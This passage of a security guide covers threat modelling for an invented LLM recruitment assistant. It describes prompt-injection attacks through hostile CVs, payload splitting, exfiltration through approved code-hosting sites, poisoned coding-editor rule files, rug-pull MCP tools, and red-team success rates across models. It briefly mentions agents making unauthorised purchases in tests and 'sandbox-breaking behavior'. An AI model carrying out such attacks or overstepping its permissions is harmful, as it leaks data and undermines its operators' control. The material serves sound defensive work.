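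Mapping whole ATLAS tactics to defences is less useful than mapping single techniques. *Securing Agentic AI Systems* (Arora and Hastings, 2025) maps tactics to seven security layers and assigns exfiltration to the data and infrastructure layers. But the fix for T-3 is to limit what the agent's email tool accepts, which belongs in the paper's layer for agent execution and control, so a team that followed the mapping literally would look for the fix in the wrong place.

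To find controls for leaves that describe ordinary attacks, such as the stolen HR password, Schechter and colleagues recommend the Mappings Explorer, a free tool that links ATT&CK techniques to the same NIST catalogue.

When a provider hosts the LLM, some controls need work from both the provider and the customer. Kressel and colleagues call these controls "hybrid" and advise writing down which parts each handles. In the invented case, the provider might store logs of the LLM's inputs securely, while the company decides whether those inputs include applicants' home addresses.

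### From controls to tests

Kressel and colleagues also supply interview questions for assessors, such as which permissions each plugin has and how new plugins get theirs, along with model answers that have blanks to fill in. These interviews can reveal that nobody has a policy. But the invented company's developers could truthfully answer that the database tool uses the HR account, and the assessor might never learn that the account can edit every record. A test would ask the tool to change a record from another post and check whether the database refuses.

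To make a test repeatable, the team records the input, the number of runs, the versions of the LLM and system prompt, and a definition of success that a program can check. It sets the pass threshold before the first run so that nobody can adjust it to fit the result. If ordinary code enforces the control, the threshold can be zero failures, and a few runs are enough.

When the result depends on the LLM, the threshold has to be a rate, and an average can hide the attacks that succeed most often. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz reduced the overall attack success rate against their test chatbot to 15%. The rate was 10% for direct jailbreaks and for instructions in retrieved documents, but 20% for role-play and for payload splitting, which spreads an instruction over several harmless-looking fragments. The chatbot would have met an overall threshold of 15% even though role-play and payload splitting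 exceeded it.

The invented company bases its threshold for leaf 1a on the most effective hostile CV, because an attacker would use that one. No hostile CV may work more than once in ten runs. In the company's earlier test, one worked nine times, so the leaf fails, and T-1 and T-3 have to rely on controls that come after the LLM.

A test of human approval has to cover the reviewers as well as the software. The T-1 result shows only that bookings wait until a recruiter clicks a button. Nguyen and colleagues describe approval screens that read "Update customer record" when the agent is about to change a production database directly, and reviewers who receive so many requests that they approve them without reading them. The invented company could mix five CVs with inflated scores into a batch of fifty in a test copy, and count the control as passing only if the recruiters reject all five.

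Monitoring is harder to test well. Mandiant advises watching for illogical sequences of tool calls, such as a database query followed at once by a call to an outside service. The invented assistant routinely does almost the same thing when it looks up candidates and emails them, so this rule would raise false alarms constantly. A narrower rule would flag any email that names an applicant other than its recipient. The team could test it by sending one such email in the test copy and timing how long a person takes to respond.

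### A published finding in the record

Mandiant's code-copying test, which Help Net Security reported, makes a good trial for the record because the company already had a control in place. A row for this attack might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Abuse case | Someone who can talk to the assistant has it copy private code to their own account |
| Tree path | Private code leaves the company: persuade the assistant, then send the code to an approved site |
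| ATLAS technique | AML.T0051.000, AML.T0053, AML.T0086 |
| Control | List of approved sites |
| Test | Ask the surrounding code to send a dummy file to an outside account on an approved site; it must refuse |
| Result | Fail |

An abuse case workshop would probably have produced the first entry. Copying code is one of the assistant's normal jobs, and asking who would gain from misusing that job leads quickly to someone who wants the code. The workshop might still have missed the weakness in the list of approved sites, since business staff would have little reason to know how the list works.

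The technique walk would have led the team to AML.T0086, but they would probably have wrongly marked it "applies and controlled" because a list of approved sites was in place. The SAFE-AI interview questions would miss the problem too. One question is which outside services people can reach from the system and why, and "GitHub, to store code" is a complete answer.

An attack-defence tree would have been the most likely of the three to reveal the gap. The team would have drawn the approved list as a defence and looked for a way around it, and opening an account on an approved site is an easy one to think of.

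The row shows where the finding fits, but it doesn't prove that a team would have found the weakness beforehand. The test in the row takes little enough effort to run for any agent with a list of approved sites, and it checks the rule that failed. A better control would approve particular accounts instead of whole sites.

The finding isn't an isolated case. Jurgen Kutscher, the head of Mandiant Consulting, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Rush is Reviving Old Cybersecurity Mistakes, Mandiant VP Warns* that in several tests his colleagues had talked their way into a company and then used its officially approved AI for the rest of the attack, including stealing data. Mandiant (2026) also investigated a real attack, in which an intruder took over a developer's session with an AI coding assistant, spread a worm through about 100 internal code repositories and stole the code in them. The intruder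 got in through a poisoned software package, the same kind of route as leaf 3e.

### People and time

The team for the invented assistant needs a recruiter, a developer who knows the code, a security specialist and someone who understands LLMs. Kressel and colleagues recommend adding AI specialists to an organisation's usual risk roles. Kutscher suggested that some basic mistakes may happen because chief security officers aren't always involved when companies deploy AI.

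Schechter and colleagues suggest deciding who else to invite by imagining that the system has failed and asking whom you would call. They recommend at least two meetings, one at the start to agree on the scope and one near the end to get comments on a draft.

Few figures exist for the time needed. The abuse case workshop, a full technique walk and the two meetings would together take participants about two working days, not including drawing trees or writing tests. This is a planning estimate and is not based on measurements from real projects.

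Some applications need less work than this. The opening-hours chatbot may need only one or two rows, no attack trees and a quick pass through the techniques, with most of them grouped together. NIST's catalogue also grades controls by impact. The baseline for low-impact systems includes system monitoring, but least privilege starts at moderate impact, and monitoring of accounts for unusual use starts at high impact. A small team could still restrict the chatbot's permissions, since that takes almost no effort when an application has no tools.

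### A file beside the code

The record is easiest to keep accurate as a plain text file in the same repository as the application's code and system prompt. A developer who adds a tool can then change the record in the same update, and the reviewer sees both. Row T-3 might look like this:

```
id: T-3
abuse_case: RA-3
tree_path: data theft, 1a + 2a
atlas: [AML.T0051.001, AML.T0086]    # data version 2026.07
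control: fixed email template
test: tests/email_free_text
pass_if: tool refuses 12 of 12
latest_result: refused 12 of 12
residual_risk: 3
owner: internal tools lead
date: 2026-11-12
```

The repository can run the tests automatically and block a release if one fails. It also keeps every earlier version of the record, so the team can see when a risk score changed and who changed it. The date on each test result helps the team decide whether to repeat the test. The record lists the application's open weaknesses, so the company should limit who can read it.

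### Who accepts the residual risk

According to Kressel and colleagues, an organisation must accept, transfer or ignore its residual risk, or manage it in some other way, such as insurance. Mandiant found that regular threat modelling helps leaders choose between accepting a risk and paying for further controls, because it shows them which risks the technical staff can't remove.

Whoever accepts a risk should be able to pay for a fix and be accountable for any harm, which rules out the developer who built the control. In the invented company, the head of recruitment can accept T-1's score of 6, with a written reason and an end date, because that department would have to deal with a bad interview list. A director decides whether to accept the risk in the data theft tree, since a leak would affect the whole company.

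T-2 is different because it would mostly harm applicants, who have no say in the decision. The company also can't accept unlawful discrimination as a business risk. The recruiters want to keep typing their own criteria, but the test shows that nothing stops them from filtering by age. The HR director therefore switches off free-text criteria until the control passes its test, and the recruiters go back to choosing a post from a menu.

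## How well the methods find threats: experiments and automated tools

The tests in the invented company's record can show that a control works, but not that a row is missing. MATRA's grades and CVSS-based scores can't show this either, because they rate only the branches already in the attack tree. Researchers have measured how many threats people find with some of the older methods. Since 2025, several groups have built tools in which LLMs write the first draft of a threat model.

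### Experiments with people

Two comparisons favour attack trees over misuse cases, which are closely related to abuse cases. Opdahl and Sindre (2009), in *Experimental comparison of attack trees and misuse cases for security threat identification*, tested both methods with 63 students, who seemed to find more threats with attack trees. The two researchers had proposed misuse cases themselves, so they had no obvious reason to favour attack trees. Kárpáti, Redda and colleagues (2014) made the same comparison in *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting*. According to *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (2025), both studies found that attack trees allowed better analysis, and few others have compared attack trees directly with other kinds of threat model.

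The better result in the student experiment may only mean that teams listed more threats. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, point out that Opdahl and Sindre did not assess whether the threats were correct or relevant, so a team could have raised its count with far-fetched attacks. The count also doesn't reflect how varied the threats were. In the invented company's list, for example, abuse case RA-2, the recruiter who filters by age, would add only one to the count, even though the attack trees had missed it.

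Scandariato and colleagues checked whether reported threats were correct in a study of STRIDE with 57 master's students. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams analysed a system for publishing digital newspapers, which had no security controls yet. Each team drew a data-flow diagram, went through published checklists for the six STRIDE threat types, and wrote up its findings as misuse cases. Two of the researchers independently judged every threat, accepting it if it matched a checklist entry, applied to this system and was realistic. They disagreed on fewer than 4% of 260 threats.

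The average team found 21 correct threats, reported 5 incorrect ones and overlooked 39. The researchers summarised this with two measures:

- Precision is the share of reported threats that are correct, TP / (TP + FP), where TP is the number of correct threats and FP the number of incorrect ones. It averaged 0.81.
- Recall is the share of existing threats that the team found, TP / (TP + FN), where FN is the number of overlooked threats. It averaged 0.36.

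Results varied widely between teams. One team found 53 threats and missed 2, though it also reported 15 incorrect ones, more than any other team. Another found 8 and missed 52. Teams spent about 25 hours each, half of it writing up their results, and those that spent longer did not find more. On average, they found 1.8 correct threats per hour spent looking for them.

The students rated the work as easy or of normal difficulty and did not realise how much they had missed. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more. In the third year, four new teams analysed a version with login and access controls. Their recall was 0.31 and their precision 0.76, and the work took almost three times as long.

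In this study, an "overlooked" threat is a checklist entry that applied to the system but was missing from the team's report. The students had the checklist and still left out about two-thirds of the threats that applied. A technique walk makes such omissions less likely because every technique needs a verdict and a blank row is easy to see, but people can still carelessly mark a technique "not reachable".

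In *Security Risk Assessment Methods* (2016), a thesis based on experiments with students and professionals, Labunets concludes that catalogues of threats and controls can affect how well a method works. Diagrams made methods seem easier to use, but people found the diagrams less useful once they grew too big to follow. This supports Shostack's advice to keep each tree to a page.

None of the software in these comparisons contained an LLM, and none of the experiments tested an ATLAS walk or a combination of the three methods. The percentages therefore can't be applied to the invented recruitment assistant. The tendency to stop too early probably does apply, since it has little to do with the kind of software. The students only had to name threats, but because the invented team's application uses an LLM, the team also has to find out how often a hostile CV works.

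### Early drafting tools without accuracy figures

Drafting tools prompt an LLM to write a threat model from a description of the application and a catalogue of threats. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) proposes such a tool for applications that contain LLMs. The tool takes a data-flow diagram, design documents and any earlier threat models as input. A search component adds relevant passages, including entries from ATLAS and OWASP's list, to the LLM's prompt. Other software checks the draft and summarises its quality in a "health score".

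In the much simpler early trial, the researchers described a small application to ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo in one prompt and asked for a threat model. The chatbot offered to cover the whole system or one component and asked which framework to use. This encouraged the researchers to continue, but they did not measure accuracy, and they note that no agreed benchmark for threat models exists. Instead, they list 20 candidate measures, from the probability that an attack succeeds to whether engineers like the tool.

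*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that adds a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks on AI agents, such as prompt injection and unsafe tool calls. Three models that can read images each examine a diagram of the application and list threats, and a fourth LLM merges the lists. The researchers first fine-tuned the image models on about 1,200 software-generated diagrams with labelled threats.

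In one example, a model found only prompt injection before this training. Afterwards it also found context poisoning and unsafe tool calls, and suggested a control for each. The evaluation consists of examples like this one and graphs of the training process. The researchers say the graphs show signs of overfitting, meaning that the model had partly memorised its training diagrams. They conclude that ASTRIDE makes threat identification more accurate, but they don't report how many threats it found and missed. The examples show that the platform runs and can produce sensible output on diagrams of agents.

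### Counting planted flaws

Researchers can test a threat-modelling tool on software with known flaws and check its results against them. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) did this in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, using a working version of ThreMoLIA, developed with the telecoms company Ericsson. They chose two applications that programmers had deliberately made insecure for training purposes. AzureGoat, a cloud application, had 7 known flaws. VulnBank, a fictional bank, had 63, of which 10 concerned its AI customer support.

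The researchers gave the diagrams and descriptions to ThreMoLIA, running on GPT-5, and to Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which applies a fixed library of STRIDE threats to a diagram. Neither tool received the list of flaws. An expert then counted a flaw as covered if at least one threat in the draft described it or the condition that made it possible. These are the results for VulnBank:

| Tool and input | Flaws covered, out of 63 | Share |
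|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool | 35 | 56% |
| ThreMoLIA, diagram only | 46 | 73% |
| ThreMoLIA, with some documentation | 54 | 86% |
| ThreMoLIA, with more documentation | 52 | 83% |
| The last two drafts merged | 58 | 92% |

ThreMoLIA also covered all 7 flaws in AzureGoat, while Microsoft's tool covered 4, bringing their totals to 65 and 39 out of 70. Microsoft's tool missed all 10 AI flaws, but these explain only part of the gap, since the totals without them are 55 and 39 out of 60.

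The total of 65 uses ThreMoLIA's best result on VulnBank, which merges two sets of runs. The total would have been 53 out of 70 with only the diagram. Merging drafts is still useful for any team, since the two drafts evidently missed different flaws. The extra documentation in the third ThreMoLIA run did not help by itself.

The measure favours long lists because Adamov and colleagues did not count false positives, on the grounds that a threat can be valid even if this particular application has no matching flaw. That is reasonable for a design review, but it means nobody knows how many threats a reader had to go through to find the 65. GPT-5 might also have seen these public applications in training. The researchers renamed them as a precaution, but the model could still recognise a familiar design.

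### Attack trees from source code, judged by LLMs

Leo, Dykyi and colleagues (2026), in *THREATFOREST*, a July paper from Amazon, go further and start from an application's source code. ThreatForest works in stages:

1. One LLM agent reads the repository and summarises the application's services, data flows and logins.
2. Another agent writes threats that refer to those parts.
3. For each threat, an agent draws an attack tree with AND and OR nodes.
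4. A smaller language model matches each step of the tree to the ATT&CK technique whose description is most similar. It can use other catalogues instead.
5. An agent proposes a control for each matched technique.
6. Ordinary software calculates how likely an attacker is to reach each step and compiles the report.

People can correct the summary, answer questions about the application and edit the threats before the trees are drawn, or they can let the process run unattended. Ordinary code checks each stage for missing fields and references to parts that don't exist, but it can't catch a well-formed entry that is wrong.

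The researchers ran ThreatForest with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on seven sample cloud applications, including a chatbot. Three LLM raters scored every item, and a fourth could confirm or lower their scores, which ran from 0 (unacceptable) to 1 (excellent). For technique matches, the score is simply the share that the raters found defensible. The researchers also asked the same LLM to write a complete threat model in one go, without the separate stages:

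| | ThreatForest | One LLM call |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Technique matches | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Controls | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Attack steps per application | 240 | 87 |
| Different techniques per application | 89 | About 29 |
| Time | 9.2 minutes | 6.9 minutes |
| Cost | $7.78 | $1.33 |

ThreatForest produces nearly three times as many attack steps as a single model call, but the single call scored better on everything except the trees. ThreatForest is weakest at matching attack steps to techniques. In the chatbot's tree, one step was that an insider already had access to the database, and the software matched it to "Serverless Execution", a technique for running code in the cloud. It sensibly matched a later step, searching the stored chats, to "Chat Messages".

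With 29% of matches correct, about 170 of the 240 for an average application are wrong. The errors also affect the order of the report, which lists the most likely paths first, because the probability calculation uses the similarity between a step and its matched technique. Leo and colleagues suggest having an LLM choose the techniques, since the single call was more than twice as accurate. The two results aren't fully comparable, though, because the single call was matching techniques to its own, much shorter trees.

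LLMs gave all these scores. The researchers planned a review by human experts but published before it took place. They had an LLM from a different family score a sample, and its quality scores were within one level of the panel's 97.6% of the time. But the scale has only five levels, and the scores matched exactly only about half the time. The LLMs may also miss the same things.

LLM judges can be good enough if people correct them first. In *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), which covers the related job of writing reports on attackers, senior security experts drafted the scoring rules and criticised the judge's reasoning over two rounds. The judge then agreed with them more than 95% of the time. A team that wants an LLM to grade its threat models should expect to do similar work, and to repeat some of it for each new kind of application.

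The raters also received the same summary of the application that ThreatForest had worked from. If the first agent had overlooked a tool, the raters could not have noticed that threats to it were missing, and calibration would not fix this.

### Comparisons with experts' threat models

*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models, generated by six LLM-based tools for two applications with biometric login, with four reference sets of threats representing what novices and experts find. The generated models somewhat resembled the human lists but performed poorly overall, and they were worst at finding the threats that experts had found. The choice of prompt mattered about as much as the reasoning ability of the LLM.

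*Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested three LLMs, o1, o3 and Sonnet, on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The LLMs found plausible threats, including some that were not among the known ones, but their output lacked the depth and reliability of experts' work.

These results are hard to reconcile with ThreMoLIA's 65 out of 70. Part of the explanation is that GPT-5 is newer than o1 or o3, but the answer keys probably matter more. Training applications contain textbook flaws, such as web pages that run an attacker's script, and LLMs are trained on a lot of text about those. An expert who studies a biometric login can name attacks that depend on how that system stores and compares faces. In the invented recruitment assistant, hidden text in a CV is a textbook threat, while the calendar tool's guest field, which can leak data through invitations, is closer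 to one an expert would name.

The studies also scored threats differently. Adamov and colleagues had an expert decide whether a threat described a flaw. Mollaeefar and colleagues automated the matching with sentence transformers, programs that compare the meanings of two pieces of text. ThreatForest used the same kind of program to match steps to techniques, and its matches were weak. Matching two threats is a different task, but some of the drafts' low scores could still be errors in the scoring.

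Answer keys written by human experts also have flaws, because the experts disagree, work at different levels of detail and miss threats. If a tool finds a real threat that the expert overlooked, that threat counts as a mistake. In *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs*, at least some of the unlisted threats looked plausible, so precision measured against a fixed list is probably too low.

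### Plausible threats that nobody can use

A generated threat can be true but not useful. *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, a set of workshop slides by Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues, gives examples from a face-recognition login system. ChatGPT warned of brute force attacks and suggested limiting the number of attempts, which applies to almost any login. STRIDE-GPT, an open-source drafting tool, listed "log all successful and failed authentication attempts" as a threat, although it is a control.

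Verreydt and colleagues suggest that a useful threat description identifies the design flaw, proposes a remedy, explains why the threat matters, and fits the system being modelled. Precision and recall don't measure these qualities, so most scoring schemes would still count a generic entry about prompt injection as correct.

Drafts can also get the point of view wrong. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 5G networks in which LLMs sorted threats into STRIDE categories. The LLMs sometimes misread whose perspective a threat was written from, and they had trouble with secondary threats. An LLM that misread the perspective of a threat to the recruitment assistant might treat applicants only as attackers and overlook that their own data could leak.

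Harm to people and to the business is likely to be missing from both the drafts and the scores. A tool that reads the invented company's repository can detect that recruiters type free-text requests, but not that one recruiter wants a young team, or that the company would lose applicants' trust if a stranger wrote to them from its address. An LLM might suggest RA-2 if asked about misuse by staff. But that suggestion earns no credit when tools are scored against a list of software flaws, so researchers who tune their tools on such lists have no reason to encourage it.

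A draft also depends on what the repository contains, and the repository may not include the HR account's rights. ThreatForest's questions to the user could reveal those rights if the user knows them.

### Cheap drafts and slow reviews

Leo and colleagues argue that automated drafting makes regular threat modelling affordable. They report that organisations often skip threat modelling or reserve it for their most critical systems. A manual session usually takes 90 to 120 minutes and needs people from several teams, and most systems need more than one session. At $7.78 a run, a company could redraft an application's attack trees every month for less than $100 a year. Jedrzejewski and colleagues want the draft to regenerate whenever someone adds a component, so that people can review it at their next session.

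The price covers the LLM but not the expert review that Leo and colleagues say the output needs before anyone relies on it. If an expert spends a minute on each of the 240 attack steps, reading one draft takes four hours. Reviewing a new draft every month would then take 48 hours of expert time a year for one application, not counting any fixes.

Whether the draft saves time depends on r, the minutes needed to judge one drafted threat, and p, the share of drafted threats that are correct. Each correct threat then takes r / p minutes of review. Scandariato's students needed about 33 minutes to find a correct threat by hand. If a reviewer needs 5 minutes per threat and only 30% are correct, each correct threat takes about 17 minutes, so the draft saves time even though most of its threats are wrong. But some threats take much longer to judge, including any that depend on the HR account's rights.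 At 20 minutes per threat with half of them correct, each correct threat takes 40 minutes, and the team would be faster working by hand.

Few people have measured how well reviewers judge which threats on a list are realistic. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) describes the design of an experiment on this step. Participants read about changes to a GitHub repository and the deployment of software on a cluster of servers, then decide which of the listed threats are realistic and justify each choice. Some can ask an LLM for help. Results from such experiments would be better evidence of the value of drafting tools than another comparison of coverage.

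The calculation also assumes that the reviewer judges each threat. A long, tidy report with probabilities and technique numbers looks finished, and Scandariato's students believed they had done well when they had missed most of the threats on the list. Reviewers also tend to focus on what is in the draft, so they may correct thirty entries without asking whether one is missing.

The invented company therefore draws its own trees first and runs a drafting tool afterwards, as a second opinion. The overlap between the two lists gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If the first list has n₁ valid threats, the second has n₂, and m appear in both, the estimated total is:

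N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the team found 20 threats, the tool found 24 valid ones, and 12 were on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 24 / 12 = 40. The two lists contain 32 different threats, so about 8 are still missing. The estimate assumes that the lists are independent and that every threat is equally easy to find. Neither is quite true, because the team and the tool will both find the hostile CV and may both miss the recruiter. The number missing is therefore probably higher than 8. A team that drew its trees after reading the tool's draft would see a large overlap and wrongly conclude that almost nothing was missing.

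## What a change of model, tools or scope does to the threat model

A threat model describes an application as it was on one date. The invented company's record of 16 November 2026 covers a recruitment assistant with one LLM version, four tools and 12 recruiters, and each verdict, score and test result depends on some of those facts. If the company changes one of them, part of the record becomes wrong. Redoing everything would take about two working days, so it helps to know which parts a given change affects:

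| Change | Usually still valid | Needs redoing |
|---|---|---|
| New LLM or version | Data-flow diagram, most of each attack tree, results for controls in ordinary code | Success rates measured on the old LLM, and the likelihoods based on them |
| New tool or wider permission | Abuse cases for other features | Data-flow diagram, attack trees, "not reachable" verdicts |
| Edited system prompt | Diagram and trees | Every test whose result depends on the LLM |
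| New retrieval source or memory | The ways data can get out | The ways instructions can get in, including the verdicts on AML.T0070 and AML.T0080 |
| New users, data, countries or autonomy | Most technical paths | Impact ratings, threat sources, abuse cases, accepted risks |

### A new LLM or version

An attack tree depends mainly on what the LLM can read and what the surrounding code will run, so most of it stays the same when the LLM changes. In the invented data theft tree, an applicant can still hide instructions in a CV, and the calendar tool can still write to outside guests. The tree gains a new branch only if the new LLM accepts a kind of input the old one could not. If it accepts images, for example, an applicant could put instructions in a photograph. Success rates measured on the old LLM no longer apply and need to be measured again.

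Gray Swan, the security firm behind the public competition with 272,000 attempts, has turned the attacks that worked on several LLMs into a benchmark. It covers coding, tool use and computer use, in which an agent operates a graphical interface. These are the chances that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 tries:

| LLM | July 2026 | September 2026, larger attack set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
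| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |

Schneier on Security and The Decoder reported the July figures. The September figures come from Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Each developer used about 1,800 attacks, but Anthropic turned off its injection protections while OpenAI left Astra's safeguards on, so the two companies' results are only roughly comparable.

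An upgrade within one family can cut the rate by two-thirds, as the move from Sol to Astra did. A team that replaced Opus 5 with Sol in July would have faced ten times the rate. A test result can also go out of date even if the team changes nothing. The rate for Opus 5 more than doubled between July and September under the same name, after the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

The ranking of LLMs also depends on the attacker. Anthropic reports results for two versions of Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, on the same 40 coding scenarios with 200 tries each. Gray Swan trained the newer version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of tries that succeeded with the LLMs' thinking mode on. The last column shows the results with Anthropic's probes added, which check tool results for injected instructions before the LLM acts on them.

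| LLM | Older attacker | Newer attacker | Newer attacker, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |

Opus 5 drops from second best to worst against the newer attacker. Anthropic considers this test far more favourable to attackers than real conditions, because Gray Swan trained the newer attacker on the test scenarios. Even so, a team that chose Opus 5 because of the first column would have had little warning of the drop.

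The ranking of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models also depends on the test. In OpenAI's own indirect injection tests, reported by TechRepublic, Luna was the most resistant at 2.94%, followed by Terra at 3.32% and Sol at 3.77%. Gray Swan's July benchmark reversed the order, with 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. Conley and Chang (2026) likewise found in the Cisco report *Proprietary Problems* that the same commercial models rank differently under single-message attacks than in longer conversations. Published rates can suggest which LLM to try first, but the team still has to rerun its own tests.

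The rerun needs new attacks as well as old ones. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks and replayed them against other LLMs. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable, worked on Opus 4.5. A team that upgrades to a more resistant LLM and only replays its old hostile CVs will probably see a success rate near zero, even if new CVs would get through. The old CVs are still worth keeping because some attacks work on many models. One group of 19 similar texts, which opened with harmless material such as a job application, succeeded on nine models.

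An automated attacker can generate new attacks. OpenAI reports that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, found a working injection against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

LLMs with similar safety scores can fail in different ways. In tests by the security vendor Reco, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 earned nearly identical safety scores, but Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time and Opus 4.8 only 1%. Opus 4.8 usually explained its refusals. An application that expects a score in every response has to handle responses without one.

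Sometimes a team has to change LLM at short notice. Anthropic temporarily suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive (Bike4Mind, *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*), so applications built on either model had to switch or stop. The invented company could prepare by running its tests on a second LLM.

### New tools and wider permissions

A new tool adds paths to the attack tree. If the tree has m ways in and n ways out, a tool that only reads outside text adds n paths, one that only sends data adds m, and one that does both adds m + n + 1. The team first redraws the data-flow diagram, then adds leaves to every tree the tool affects. Finally, it repeats the technique walk for techniques that involve tools and for any technique judged "not reachable" for a reason that cites the changed entry.

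Wider permissions are easier to overlook because the diagram may look the same. If the invented company gave its HR account access to payroll, the arrows would not change, but the existing paths would now lead to salary data, so the impact ratings would have to change.

Attack success rates don't carry over to a new kind of tool, even with the same LLM. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 8.9% of attempts when it called tools and 16.2% when it operated a graphical interface. On the larger Gray Swan benchmark, an attacker with 15 tries had a 0.0% success rate against Fable 5.1 in tool use and 4.1% in computer use.

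### Prompts, retrieval sources and memory

Teams often edit system prompts and may not think of an edit as a security change, but a few instructions can make a large difference. In OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests of workplace tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of cases. Adding a policy on when to ask for approval reduced the rate to 8.0%. The same policy reduced GPT-6 Astra's rate only from 3.4% to 3.0%. A prompt's effect therefore depends on the LLM, so the team has to test the two together. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has separate advice on approval rules and on instructions written for earlier models, which suggests that old prompts may not work as before.

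Copying part of a prompt from the web gives attackers a way to insert instructions. Developers often import rule files that tell an AI coding editor how to work. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) hid 314 malicious instructions in such files and tested them on Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The editors ran the attacker's commands 41% to 84% of the time, depending on the editor and the LLM. The tests used 2025 models and editors set to run commands without asking, but no tested control helps much if someone pastes the attack into the instructions.

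When the team adds a retrieval source, it should find out who can edit it and add their access to the list of entry points. It should also recheck any defence that makes the LLM ignore instructions in documents. Wang and colleagues found that many defences do well on benchmarks by suppressing such instructions, then fail on tasks where the agent has to act on what it reads. If the invented company let the assistant follow a written hiring policy, the LLM would have to obey that policy and ignore instructions in other documents.

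If the invented company added memory, it could no longer rate the memory variant of AML.T0080 "not reachable". Memory also persists when other parts of the application change, so a false rule planted by an attacker would remain after a switch to a more resistant LLM. The team therefore needs to inspect or delete stored notes as part of the refresh.

### New users, data, countries or autonomy

A change of scope can alter the threat model even if every technical component stays the same. Suppose the invented company let applicants ask the assistant about their own applications. Only recruiters can currently type instructions, so the change would make direct injection by a stranger possible, and applicants would become a threat source at the chat window as well as the upload page.

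New kinds of data change the impact ratings. If CVs included medical information, a leak would do more harm, though the attacker's route would be the same. Expanding to a new country can change which traits the law protects, so the team would revisit abuse case RA-2. It should also repeat its hostile-CV tests in the languages that applicants there use.

More autonomy has the widest effect because it removes people from the process. Many controls in the record rely on a recruiter noticing something. Once the recruiter no longer looks, those controls no longer work, and any acceptance of residual risk based on them should lapse.

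### Changes that nobody announces

Providers also change LLMs without telling customers. *Evaluation Blindness* describes a well-known early case from March 2023, when developers using GPT-4 noticed changes in how it followed instructions and wrote code, although OpenAI had announced no update. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) measured how common such changes are. The study sent hourly requests to 189 LLM services from 10 providers for more than four months and compared the probabilities each LLM assigned to the next token. It found 37 suspected changes, affecting 29 services at seven providers. Asked about some of the earlier cases, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

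All but three of the 37 involved open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A customer might expect such a model to stay the same, but the company running it can alter the version it serves. The method can detect very small changes, so the figures show that services changed but not that they became easier to attack.

One model name can also cover several LLMs, even when the provider discloses this. Anthropic's safety filters pass some requests to an older model. In the test with the older Shade attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests to Fable 5.1 that got a valid response. Attacks succeeded on 9.8% of the requests that went to an older model and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered. The next release changed the proportions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocks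 about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's own applications. Opus 4.8 still answers blocked cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests.

Even professional testers can miss a changed default. Gray Swan found that some Claude 5 runs it had labelled "without thinking" had used thinking, because it is on by default in the newest models.

Outside tools can change after a team has approved them. *MCP-38* (2026), a list of threats to MCP systems, calls this a "rug pull" when an attacker does it. Current MCP clients don't warn users when a tool's definition changes. In an example from *ETDI* (2025), a wallpaper tool keeps its name and version number but starts searching the user's documents for financial files and uploading them.

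The public registry of MCP servers doesn't help much in spotting this, because it doesn't record versions of the tools themselves. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared 37,160 pairs of successive versions from 8,900 servers, but could therefore check only descriptions, package names and addresses. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites a study by Bharti that followed 19,099 servers for 88.6 days. Descriptions changed for only 8.6% of them, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of the changes.

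Behaviour can change while the version number stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent identical requests to tools on 16 MCP servers. From day 22 onwards, seven tools gave different results than on the first day, although every server's recorded version was unchanged.

### How to notice a change

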